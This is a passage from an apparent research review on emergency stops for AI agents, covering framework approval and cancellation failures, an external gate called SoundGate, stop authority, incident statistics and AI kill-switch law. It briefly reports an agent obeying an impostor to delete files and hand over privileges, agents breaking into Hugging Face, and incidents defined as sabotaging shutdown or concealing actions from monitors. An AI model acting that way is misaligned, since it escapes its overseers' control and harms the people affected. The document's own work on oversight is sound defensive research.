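- **Approval:** while the run waits for a person's decision, no action under the control takes effect.
- **Rejection:** an action that the person rejects never takes effect.
- **Resuming:** each action takes effect at most once, even if the framework repeats some of its work.
- **Cancellation and timeout:** once the operator has seen that the run has stopped, nothing more from it takes effect.

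An action takes effect at its commit point. No framework formally promises everything that Khan infers from the controls' names and documentation. For example, LangGraph describes a pause in "graph execution", which suggests that the whole run waits rather than just one branch.

The main tests used no AI model. Each was a small program that exercised one control and logged when every action took effect, and Khan decided beforehand what would count as a failure. The table gives the results:

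| Framework | Action takes effect during an approval pause | Action repeats after resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
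| CrewAI | Has no approval before an action | No result | Yes | After the deadline, but before CrewAI reports it |

The approval failure happens because a framework can run two branches at once. Suppose an agent proposes a refund, which needs a manager's approval, and in the same step emails the customer that the money is on its way. The framework pauses the refund branch, but the email branch keeps running. If the manager then rejects the refund, the customer has already received an email promising it.

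A faster manager wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the framework returns control to anyone who could make the decision. In one demonstration, a real web request arrived 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph and found that its pause holds back later steps but not other actions in the current step. All 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request took effect during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch.

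After an approval, LangGraph restarts the paused step from its beginning, so a step that charged a customer's card before asking for approval would charge it again. LlamaIndex and the Microsoft and OpenAI frameworks avoid this by recording completed work.

Whether cancellation works can depend on details the operator never sees. In all five Python frameworks, a tool running in a separate thread could finish its action after the operator had seen the cancellation. Tools that Python can interrupt stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them, but the equivalent tools in LangGraph.js, a JavaScript framework, kept running.

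The timeout tests were less uniform because LangGraph and Microsoft's framework have no built-in time limit for a run, so Khan had to impose one from outside. OpenAI's framework has the most cautious design. It doesn't let developers set a time limit on a tool it can't interrupt, so they discover the problem while building the agent.

### How often the approval failure occurs

Khan next connected LangGraph to four live models and gave them three tasks that tend to trigger the approval failure. Each model attempted each task 100 times. The important action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18 percent. By model, the count was 133 of 300 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0 for DeepSeek's model. With GPT-4o, two other frameworks failed about as often, LlamaIndex in 121 of 300 runs and LangGraph.js in 143.

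The failure occurred every time a model requested the important action together with another one. Khan notes that this follows almost directly from how the scheduler works, so the uncertainty is in how often models make such requests. The 18 percent figure comes from tasks selected to provoke them. Across a broader set of ten tasks, also written for the study, GPT-4o made such requests 14 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made them 4 percent of the time.

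Exposure in everyday use seems to be even lower. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on an independent benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 batches of requests that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in 9 of its 52 batches, while Claude never did. The models mostly looked up information in parallel and then made changes one at a time.

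Operators can't rely on that habit, because it varies with the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each involved two consequential steps, such as deploying a program and announcing it, the model requested both steps together in all 500 runs. Such work isn't unusual. In the customer service benchmark, 39 percent of the shop's tasks and 30 percent of the airline's require at least two changes. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may divide their work differently.

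Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures. Six concerned repeated work, two concerned cancellation, and five concerned approvals in parallel branches, but none of those five described an action that took effect while somebody was deciding. The tests therefore show that the controls can fail in this way, but not how often companies lose money because of it.

Moving to a more durable workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan tried Temporal, which records each completed step so long jobs can survive a crash. It kept steps from being repeated, but a parallel action still took effect while another branch waited for approval. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that it would prevent this.

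### A gate outside the framework

Khan's remedy, called SoundGate, is a separate program that decides whether each action may go ahead. Before a tool acts, it submits the identity of the run and a key for the action, which must stay the same if the framework repeats it. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse the action.
2. If the gate has already released the action, refuse it as a duplicate.
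3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse it.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the refund example, the email would need approval too. The framework would still run both branches at once, but the email's branch could only submit a request and wait. The agent could keep looking things up in the meantime. When Khan routed every action in the 1,200 live runs through the gate, none took effect during the pause.

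This kind of fence works only if every action must pass through it. If a developer forgets to connect one tool, that tool acts without permission and nobody is warned. In Khan's stronger version, the operating system blocks each tool from every network address except the gate's. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time somebody uses it, which is inconvenient but much safer than an unnoticed gap.

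Blocking the network doesn't stop a tool from writing to a shared file or passing a message to another program on the same computer. Khan tried three such routes, and they all worked until Khan added further restrictions, after which the operating system blocked all three.

The gate had no failures in 1,200 runs, as a correct gate should, and this is little evidence of whether a company would connect all its tools to it. The wrapper that connects a tool takes only 22 lines of Python, but Khan expects finding every tool in a large body of software to take the most work. The gate also depends on correct keys. It won't recognise a repeated action if the framework generates a new key each time, and it will refuse the second of two different payments if they share a key.

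The gate also can't recall an action it has released. For example, in some payments a shop first reserves the customer's money and later collects it. If a manager approves the reservation but rejects the collection, the money stays reserved until somebody cancels the reservation.

### Comparing places for a stop

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. The NCSC advises organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model or framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. It also advises them to keep running the agent separate from running the model, and to keep both separate from the surrounding infrastructure.

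Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent immediately. Infosecurity Magazine explains that the ways to do this include cutting off the agent's access to the network and to its model. Without its model, an agent can't choose a new action, but a tool that has already received its instructions may still finish. Cutting off network access blocks that tool's outside effects, but it doesn't stop a job that another company's server has already accepted.

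NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform confines each agent to a sandbox, and the company claims the platform can use separate hardware to quarantine an agent that tries to leave. Blycha and colleagues cite NVIDIA's press release of 28 September 2026 for this. If the claim is right, an agent that took over its server's operating system would not also control the stop. The hardware would still need a reliable signal that the agent was trying to leave the sandbox.

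Each place for a stop shares something different with the agent:

| Where the stop is | What it may share with the agent | What it can survive | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Model, memory, process and server | Loss of contact with the operator, if the agent is designed to halt then | Faults that affect the agent's judgement or keep it from responding |
| In the runtime or framework | Scheduler, server and operating system | A model that ignores instructions | Parallel branches, separate threads and work on other computers |
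| In the network, including a gate | Network equipment and administrator accounts | A crash or takeover of the agent's server | Unlisted routes and effects on the agent's own computer |
| In the credentials | Identity provider and administrator accounts | A crash or takeover of the agent's server | Surviving credentials and actions past their last permission check |
| In separate hardware | Power, building and management network | A takeover of the agent's operating system | Work that outside services have already accepted |

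Stops further down the table tend to share less with the agent, but they can still fail together. If one administrator account can open the gate, restore the credentials and release the hardware quarantine, anyone who steals that account can defeat all three. An owner can look for such dependencies by assuming each serious fault in turn has already happened and working out which stops would still operate.

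Suppose the payment agent has its own pause button and a gate on another company server, and the bank has agreed to freeze the account if the owner telephones. A runaway loop on the agent's server would disable the pause button but not the gate. If a network failure cut off the operators but left the agent connected to the bank, the operators could reach neither the button nor the gate. A thief with the administrator account could open the gate. The telephone call would work in all three cases, as long as the bank doesn't verify callers by sending a code to the company's email.

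The call might take 20 minutes, and at 20 payments a minute another 400 would go out, so it would make a poor main stop. It is valuable as a second stop because the faults that disable the gate would probably not affect the call.

### Less information and another point of failure

A stop outside the agent usually has less information than the agent. A gate at the bank connection can detect that the agent is trying to pay £900 to a certain account, but not that the agent has misread the invoice. If separation meant using no information from the agent, the stop would miss many faults that the agent's records reveal.

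The stop can receive that information without depending on it. The agent's warnings should be able to trigger the stop, but its reassurances should not be able to prevent it. For example, the gate closes if the payroll agent reports that a file looks corrupt, but it still compares the payments with the bank's own figures when the agent reports that everything is in order. People can likewise watch the agent's screen for signs of trouble and use separate equipment to halt the agent, but they must not treat a normal-looking screen as proof that nothing is wrong.

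A separate stop can also break. SoundGate is designed so that when the gate fails, the agent can't act. Khan tested this by leaving the gate off in one session and killing it partway through another. Both times, the agent's next action did not go ahead. After a restart, the gate used a log to recover its record of which actions had been released and which runs had been cancelled. If anything other than the log's last entry is damaged, the gate won't start until someone repairs the log.

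Every agent that relies on the gate stops working when the gate does. A gate that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. That is a nuisance for an agent that handles invoices, but one that orders urgent medicines would need another way to get its work done. The gate adds little burden in normal use. In a customer service trial, it released all 20 legitimate changes and added about a thousandth of a second to each.

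Running several copies of the gate reduces the downtime. When Khan linked three copies and killed the leading one, another took over within 1.9 seconds with the record of what the gate had already released intact. But this was a single demonstration, and the copies run the same code, so one bug could stop all three or make them decide wrongly.

Khan found such bugs during development. In one, a tool could get a held action released by resubmitting it without asking for approval, and a later decision could then release it again. Khan fixed this and another fault in the record of decisions, then compared the gate with a mathematical model of its rules over 12 million operations and found no differences. Checking on this scale is practical because the gate follows only a few rules, and would be much harder for a stop that had to interpret everything the agent was doing.

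The owner can also combine several monitors so that one failure does less harm. Suppose each monitor misses 1 in 100 bad batches of payments and wrongly objects to 1 in 100 good ones, and that their errors are independent. The result depends on how many monitors must object before the system stops:

| Rule for stopping | Bad batches that get through | Good batches that the system stops |
|---|---|---|
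| One monitor objects | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Either of two objects | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 50 |
| Both of two object | About 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| At least two of three object | About 1 in 3,400 | About 1 in 3,400 |

With three monitors, the chance that at least two make the same error is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003. This arrangement makes both kinds of error less often than a single monitor, so adding equipment doesn't have to cause more false stops.

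The calculation holds only while the errors are independent. If all three monitors take the staff count from the personnel database, none of them will detect the import that duplicated every employee. Giving one monitor the bank's figures wouldn't be enough, because the other two would outvote it. At least two of the three need sources that the faulty import can't affect.

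## Who may stop a system, and what a wrong stop costs

People may not use a stop even when it is separate, reliable and within arm's reach. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, near Boston. The steps caught him, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing for more than twenty minutes. Two pulled at him briefly and moved on, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and the man died ten days later.

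Perez uses this case to argue that a working stop button isn't enough, because people must also know they may press it and be willing to. After the death, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The campaign may have helped, but one later incident isn't enough evidence, and news coverage of the death may also have contributed.

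Perez proposes four questions for any stop:

- What is it possible to stop, at which point, how quickly and with what side effects?
- Who may order the stop, and against whose objection?
- What evidence justifies it?
- Whose knowledge counts in the decision?

The answers become more complicated as the technology does. This table condenses Perez's comparison of four cases:

| | Escalator | Chemical plant | Railway | AI agent |
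|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a stop halts | The whole machine, at once | The process, in a set order | One train, which affects others on the line | One part of the system at a time |
| Who may stop it | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers also act | Developer, deployer and infrastructure company, each for its own part |
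| Evidence | A hazard that anyone can see | A measurement past a preset limit | Signals and alarms defined in a rule book | Mostly the company's own judgement |
| Whose knowledge counts | Anyone's | Certified experts' and officials' | Passengers' and staff's | Divided among developer, deployer and user |

One bystander at an escalator can see the danger, has the right to act and can reach the stop button. The evidence, authority and access needed to stop an AI agent may belong to three different parties. Suppose a supplier notices that a customer's payment agent has sent it the same payment four times. The supplier can't access the agent. The customer can cut the agent's connection to the bank, but only the company that runs the model can stop the model from answering. The company that sells the agent may earn a fee on every payment, which gives it a reason to doubt the supplier.

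### What stopped 241 harmful systems

Perez's study of AI incidents also shows who or what stopped the systems that did halt. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez used 80 to develop classification rules and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify the rest. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements by a procedure fixed in advance, which included deciding some cases personally.

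Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental. Of the remaining 1,213, 972 (80 percent) had no stop under a strict definition. For example, in 2016 a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and continued its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop because the harm was already over.

In the other 241 incidents, the most common stop was a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76 incidents). Government agencies ordered 58 stops and courts ordered 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. The least common was a technical cutoff inside the system, the "kill switch" of popular discussion, which accounted for 32.

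Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 unstopped cases, somebody had a stop available and didn't use it, as at Davis station. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something was missing. What was missing depended heavily on how independently the system acted:

| Type of system | Legal or institutional authority missing | Technology missing | Share that lacked authority |
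|---|---|---|---|
| Produces an output for a person to use | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Of the 30 technical gaps in the bottom row, 15 involved vehicles, 8 involved robots, 6 involved software agents and one involved another system. Six cases are too few to say much about agents that make payments or edit records, so the row does not show that software agents mostly lack a technical stop.

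The reliability of the coding also varies. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 percent of cases, but they would often agree by chance because "no stop" is so common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 63 percent of the time. On whether a stop was feasible, the models agreed in 60 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.32. They can also agree on a wrong answer. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they had agreed, chosen mostly for difficulty, and changed five.

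The 80 percent figure holds up fairly well as a description of this database. It rises to about 86 percent if Perez resolves the contested cases the other way. The finding that authority was usually missing is weaker, because one of the coding rules partly produced it. The rule counted deepfakes and similar material spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove them. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases that lacked authority. Without those cases, the share lacking authority would fall from 80 to 58 percent, which is still a majority.

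### Four ways to allocate authority

Letting anyone present stop a system is the fastest arrangement. It suits hazards that an untrained person can recognise and machines that are safe to stop. The drawback is misuse. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. London's railway byelaws punish such misuse with a fine. Washington's transit authority avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons for fear of pranks. It put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

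Perez would require equipment that an agent controls to have a manual stop that anyone can use without a password. If an agent lets a connected oven overheat while a child is alone in the kitchen, the child can't stop it with an app that only the parents can open.

Current British trains use an intermediate arrangement. Pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where passengers can get off safely. This avoids stranding a burning train in a tunnel, but passengers need to know that somebody has heard them. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Similarly, an office worker who reports a faulty agent to a help desk and gets no answer may try to stop it without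 help, and might unplug the wrong server.

Reserving the emergency stop for trained operators makes sense where an abrupt stop is dangerous. US rules assign the emergency shutdown of hazardous chemical processes to "qualified operators". Under California's refinery standard, which followed a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, any employee who notices a danger may also recommend a shutdown to the operator in charge of the unit, who may order one.

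Training doesn't guarantee that operators will use their authority to stop a system. At a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault. A toxic chemical was causing the alarms, and its release killed four workers. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but the Flight Safety Foundation found in 2017 that they do so only about 3 percent of the time. Someone who has seen many alarms or unstable approaches end harmlessly tends to expect the next one to do the same.

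An automatic trip avoids human hesitation, but it moves the decision to whoever sets the limit. If a finance director can raise a payment agent's trip limit from £5,000 to £500,000 a minute without telling anyone, the finance director effectively controls the stop.

A regulator can halt a whole class of systems at once, including those whose owners want to keep running them. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model on 13 March 2019 without waiting for investigators to find the cause. China had grounded it two days earlier. Both acted within days of the second crash, which is quick for a regulator but far too slow to stop an agent that can delete a database in nine seconds. Some regulators can't act alone. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close the plant, and the Secretary of Labor must ask a court for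 an order.

| Who holds the authority | Where it works best | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone present | The danger is visible and stopping is safe | Nobody acts, or somebody acts as a prank |
| A trained operator | Stopping safely takes skill | The operator explains the warning away |
| An automatic trip | Harm is fast and measurable | The limit is wrong, or the signal never arrives |
| A regulator | The same fault affects many owners | The order comes after the harm |

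An owner can use several of these together, since they mostly fail for different reasons. For the payment agent, any employee in the finance office could have a button that closes the bank connection, the trip could close it automatically, and the bank could have authority to freeze the account. The company should let only a few of the people who can stop the agent restart it, because otherwise a colleague annoyed by the interruption might reopen the connection before anyone has found the fault.

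### Checking who gave the order

Letting more people stop a system gives an impostor more people to imitate. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, which Perez cites, describes an agent that obeyed a stranger who had changed a display name to match its owner's. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and transferred its administrative privileges. It had identified its owner mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

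The shutdown was probably the least harmful of the three actions, because the owner could restart the agent. The other two, the deletion and the transfer, weren't needed to stop it. If a control can only halt the agent, an impostor who reaches it can cause an interruption but can't take anything over. Strict identity checks matter more for commands that delete data, change permissions or restart the agent.

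A check on the stop itself can do more harm than good, because it will sometimes delay a genuine order. Suppose a company has two real emergencies a year and ten false stop requests, and each false stop costs £500. A new identity check would block all ten false requests but also delay one genuine stop in ten, at a cost of £50,000 each time:

saved = 10 × £500 = £5,000

lost = 2 × 0.1 × £50,000 = £10,000

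The company would do better without the check. But if the control were open to the internet and strangers pressed it 1,000 times a year, false stops would cost £500,000 and the check would be worth having. Escalator buttons need no password partly because only someone at the escalator can press them. A company can similarly limit access by putting the button on the control-room wall.

Perez argues that any necessary check should run outside the agent, and that the agent should have no say in whether a valid order applies to it. A stop sent as a chat message doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent has to decide for itself whether the message is genuine.

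### The law in late 2026

Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to give a human overseer "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that can bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

This requirement does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, 2026/1744, entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. It is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that European safety law already covers, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. An agent that only pays invoices would probably fall outside the high-risk categories, so the requirement would not cover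 it even then.

The Act also doesn't fully specify who may use the stop. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. National authorities can have a dangerous system withdrawn or recalled, but they can't order anyone to press the stop button. The Act doesn't define a safe state or specify who may allow a stopped system to resume.

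Perez found binding stop requirements in seven laws, but only three cover stopping a system in operation: the AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese one. The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. The Vietnamese law requires developers and providers to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also require suspension or recall. The other four laws apply to a service or its use. For example, a California law requires companies to revoke the licence of anyone who disables their system's labelling of AI-generated content.

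The count of seven out of forty makes the law look weaker than it is in some fields, because Perez left out laws that govern an existing activity, such as vehicle codes. California did not need a special AI law to suspend Cruise's permits for driverless taxis after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian, but no comparable permit exists for an agent that handles a company's accounts.

The United States has no AI-specific law that lets the government halt a running system. A bill before the House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create one. The text posted by its sponsor, Ted Lieu, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend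 particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
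- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Three of these require no deaths or financial loss, so the Secretary could sometimes act before serious harm. But incidents during structured testing are exempt. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face began in a test and ended up on other people's computers, and a company in that position might argue the exemption still applied.

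A company under an order would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

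U.S. congressional records show that the bill was introduced as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. By early October it had cosponsors from both parties but no roll-call vote, according to PolicyRisk (2026), a site that tracks legislation.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully, including any derived versions the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. California's later law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither gives anyone the power to halt the model involved.

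On 18 September 2026, Newsom returned to the idea with an executive order, which does not require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). It gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. They were also to consider placing outside evaluators in AI companies and requiring reports of a wider range of loss-of-control incidents (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Five days after the order, the governor announced experts to help carry it out (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

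### The June withdrawal and other costly stops

A stop can be wrong because there was no danger or because it halted far more than the danger required. The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 clearly raises the second problem and may also raise the first.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but Fable also had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, which was too little time to build a nationality check.

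The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding, according to Perez. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the danger justified a stop. The stop also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover. Full access took 19 days to return, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the method.

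A stop can also cause harm that continues after it ends. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order, partly because the government had treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued another order to the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico during the halt, and lifting a ban does not bring back a rig that has signed a contract elsewhere. Two drilling companies later went bankrupt.

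Stock exchanges provide better numbers because they halt trading often and record what happens next. In *Volume, Volatility, and New York Stock Exchange Trading Halts* (1994), Lee, Ready and Seguin compared halts in individual shares with periods of uninterrupted trading that matched them in time of day, length and price movement. On the first full day of trading after a halt, volume was 230 percent higher than after the matched periods, and volatility was 50 to 115 percent higher. The news behind a halt may explain part of the difference, but an effect remained after the researchers allowed for the amount of media coverage.

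The way trading restarts after a halt seems to matter a great deal. *Nasdaq Trading Halts* (Christie, Corwin and Harris, 2002) examined halts for company news. When trading resumed the same day, after five minutes in which dealers could post prices, the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled and volatility rose to over nine times its normal level. When trading resumed the next day, after 90 minutes of posted prices, the gap did not change significantly and volatility rose much less. The longer halts also gave investors a night to absorb the news, so the 90 minutes may explain only part of the difference.

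An automatic stop can bring on the event that triggers it. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5 percent and closed them for the day at 7 percent. The rule closed the markets on its first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when the session lasted about half an hour. Investors who fear being locked in have a reason to sell before prices reach the limit, and their selling pushes prices closer to it. Regulators suspended the rule after four days of trading. Prices might have fallen sharply without the rule, but it evidently did not calm the market.

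A payment agent's users could behave similarly. If staff know that the agent stops for the day after paying out £50,000, they may rush to submit their invoices in the morning, and the agent will reach the limit sooner.

### How much evidence a stop needs

People often have to decide on a stop before they know whether anything is wrong. If p is the probability that the suspected fault is real, stopping is worthwhile on average when:

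p × harm averted > (1 − p) × cost of a wrong stop

Rearranging this gives the least evidence that justifies a stop:

p > cost of a wrong stop ÷ (cost of a wrong stop + harm averted)

Suppose a real fault in a payment agent would cost £20,000, and each minute of an unnecessary stop costs £20 in delayed work. The required probability depends heavily on how long the stop lasts:

| Length of the stop | Cost if it is wrong | Probability of a fault needed |
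|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | £200 | 1% |
| 1 hour | £1,200 | 6% |
| 1 day | £28,800 | 59% |
| 3 days | £86,400 | 81% |

A clerk who sees one odd account number has ample reason to stop the agent for ten minutes while somebody phones the supplier. The clerk doesn't have to decide yet whether to stop the agent for longer, which requires stronger evidence. If the account turns out to be genuine, the agent resumes; otherwise, the company has that evidence.

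A low threshold for stopping the agent produces many false alarms. If staff stop it whenever they see a 1 percent chance of a fault, about 99 of every 100 such stops will be unnecessary. Even if the threshold was set with these false alarms in mind, after dozens of them a manager may tell staff to stop pressing the button, or an engineer may disconnect it. An owner who wants people to act on weak evidence has to limit the disruption each stop causes and avoid blaming anyone for a reasonable mistake.

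The threshold also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose a wrong stop would cost an agent's owner £1,000, while a real fault would cause £99,000 of harm, of which the owner would bear only £1,000. A 1 percent chance of a fault justifies stopping if everyone's losses count, but an owner who counted only its own would wait until the chance reached 50 percent. A regulator may stop systems too readily if the public blames it for accidents but not for lost business. This is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to either of them.

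The effects of stopping a system may be hard to reverse even if the system can be restarted quickly, so a quick restart isn't enough to justify a stop on weak evidence. A hospital can take just a minute to restart an agent that orders medicines, but a patient who missed a dose during the stop may already be worse off. A chemical plant may release gas if it shuts down abruptly. The owner of such a system should either require stronger evidence or prepare a milder stop. For example, the order grounding the 737 MAX let aircraft already in the air finish their flights. Similarly, the hospital could block new kinds of order but allow repeat prescriptions.

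Perez recommends that an emergency government order give reasons, affect as few other users as possible, state what would allow the system to resume, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. Orders under the AI Kill Switch Act have no expiry date, so a company could remain shut down on the evidence available on the first day until the Secretary or a court intervened. Under Perez's rule, the government could still have acted quickly against Anthropic's models in June, but it would have had to justify the order again to keep it in force.

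## What shows that an emergency stop is ready

A finance clerk who has both the authority and the evidence to stop the payment agent may press the button and find that nothing happens. Somebody may have moved the server that the button controls, or connected the agent to a second bank since anyone last tried it. The owner can find this out in time only by testing. "The stop works" is too vague to test, so the owner has to divide it into conditions that can each pass or fail:

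| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| The stop reaches every path to an effect | List every credential, tool, helper agent, queue and scheduled job. After a stop, try a harmless action through each. All must fail. |
| It acts within a stated time | Order a stop at the system's busiest rate, and time the last effect in the receiving service's records. |
| It works when the system and its network fail | Freeze the system's server and use the stop. Repeat with the office network disconnected. |
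| It has a named holder whom staff can reach | Send an unannounced alert at night or on a holiday, and time the order to stop. |
| It leads to a known safe state | Stop the system halfway through a task, and compare the result with a description written beforehand. |
| It reports whether it succeeded | Leave one path open on purpose, and check that the display reports a failure. |
| It has a reset and recovery procedure | Reset the stop and check that nothing restarts. Then restart from the written instructions, and check that no work is lost or done twice. |

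Testing the display, which is easy to overlook, requires making the stop fail on purpose. A display that always reports success will look correct in every drill where the stop works.

The list of paths probably takes the most work. *AI Agent Kill Switches*, Kelly's blog post for the agent-software vendor Waxell, divides stopping an agent into four jobs: ending the run, revoking the agent's authority, settling work already sent, and dealing with any helpers it started. Each job happens in a different system and can fail while the others succeed.

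People are a weak point too. In its 2014 findings on emergency equipment in the Deepwater Horizon oil rig accident, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) noted that engineers struggle to justify a failure rate below 1 in 100 for a stop once they include the person who has to trigger it. A readiness checklist from SANS, a security training organisation, includes questions about whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday and when the organisation being checked last replaced all its credentials "for real rather than on paper".

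Recovery gets less attention than stopping. Perez points out that current rules for stopping AI barely cover staged reopening, such as the one for Anthropic's two withdrawn models.

### Faults that stay hidden

Nobody notices when a payment agent's emergency stop breaks, because nobody is using it, whereas suppliers soon complain if the agent itself breaks. Kelly describes some ways that software changes can break the stop. A change to how the agent renews its credentials may cause the command that revokes them to fail, or an upgrade may register helper agents in a new way so that the stop no longer finds them. Either change may produce no error message until somebody tries to stop the agent.

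A proof test operates the stop to reveal such faults. How often to run one depends on how quickly faults develop:

average unavailability ≈ failure rate × test interval ÷ 2

Unavailability is the share of time during which the stop would not work. The division by 2 is there because a fault can appear at any point between two tests, so on average it has been present for half the interval when the next test finds it. For a stop that develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.1 a year, or one every ten years:

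| Time between tests | Average unavailability | Chance that the stop is broken just before a test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | About 10% |
| 3 months | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 1 month | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 1 week | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The formula assumes that faults arrive at a steady rate, that each test finds every fault, and that somebody repairs those faults immediately. It is accurate only when a fault is unlikely between tests. If nobody tests this stop for five years, it has about a 39 percent chance of being broken by the end.

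Norway's offshore industry has a guideline that two of a blowout preventer's functions, sealing the well around a drillpipe and sealing an open hole, must each fail less than once in 100 uses. With a fault rate of 0.1 a year, meeting that limit would require a test at least every ten weeks. The CSB adds that a company has to keep verifying that equipment designed to this level still meets it.

Kelly recommends stops that normal operation exercises all the time, such as a dead-man's switch, in which a separate program ends the agent if the agent's regular signal is missing. If the signal breaks, the agent halts and somebody notices within minutes. But this checks only the signal, so the separate program's ability to end the agent still needs a proof test. If the program has lost its permission to do so, everything will look normal until the signal stops and the agent keeps running, much as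 the fault in the breakers at Salem stayed hidden until the reactor needed them.

### Tests that miss faults

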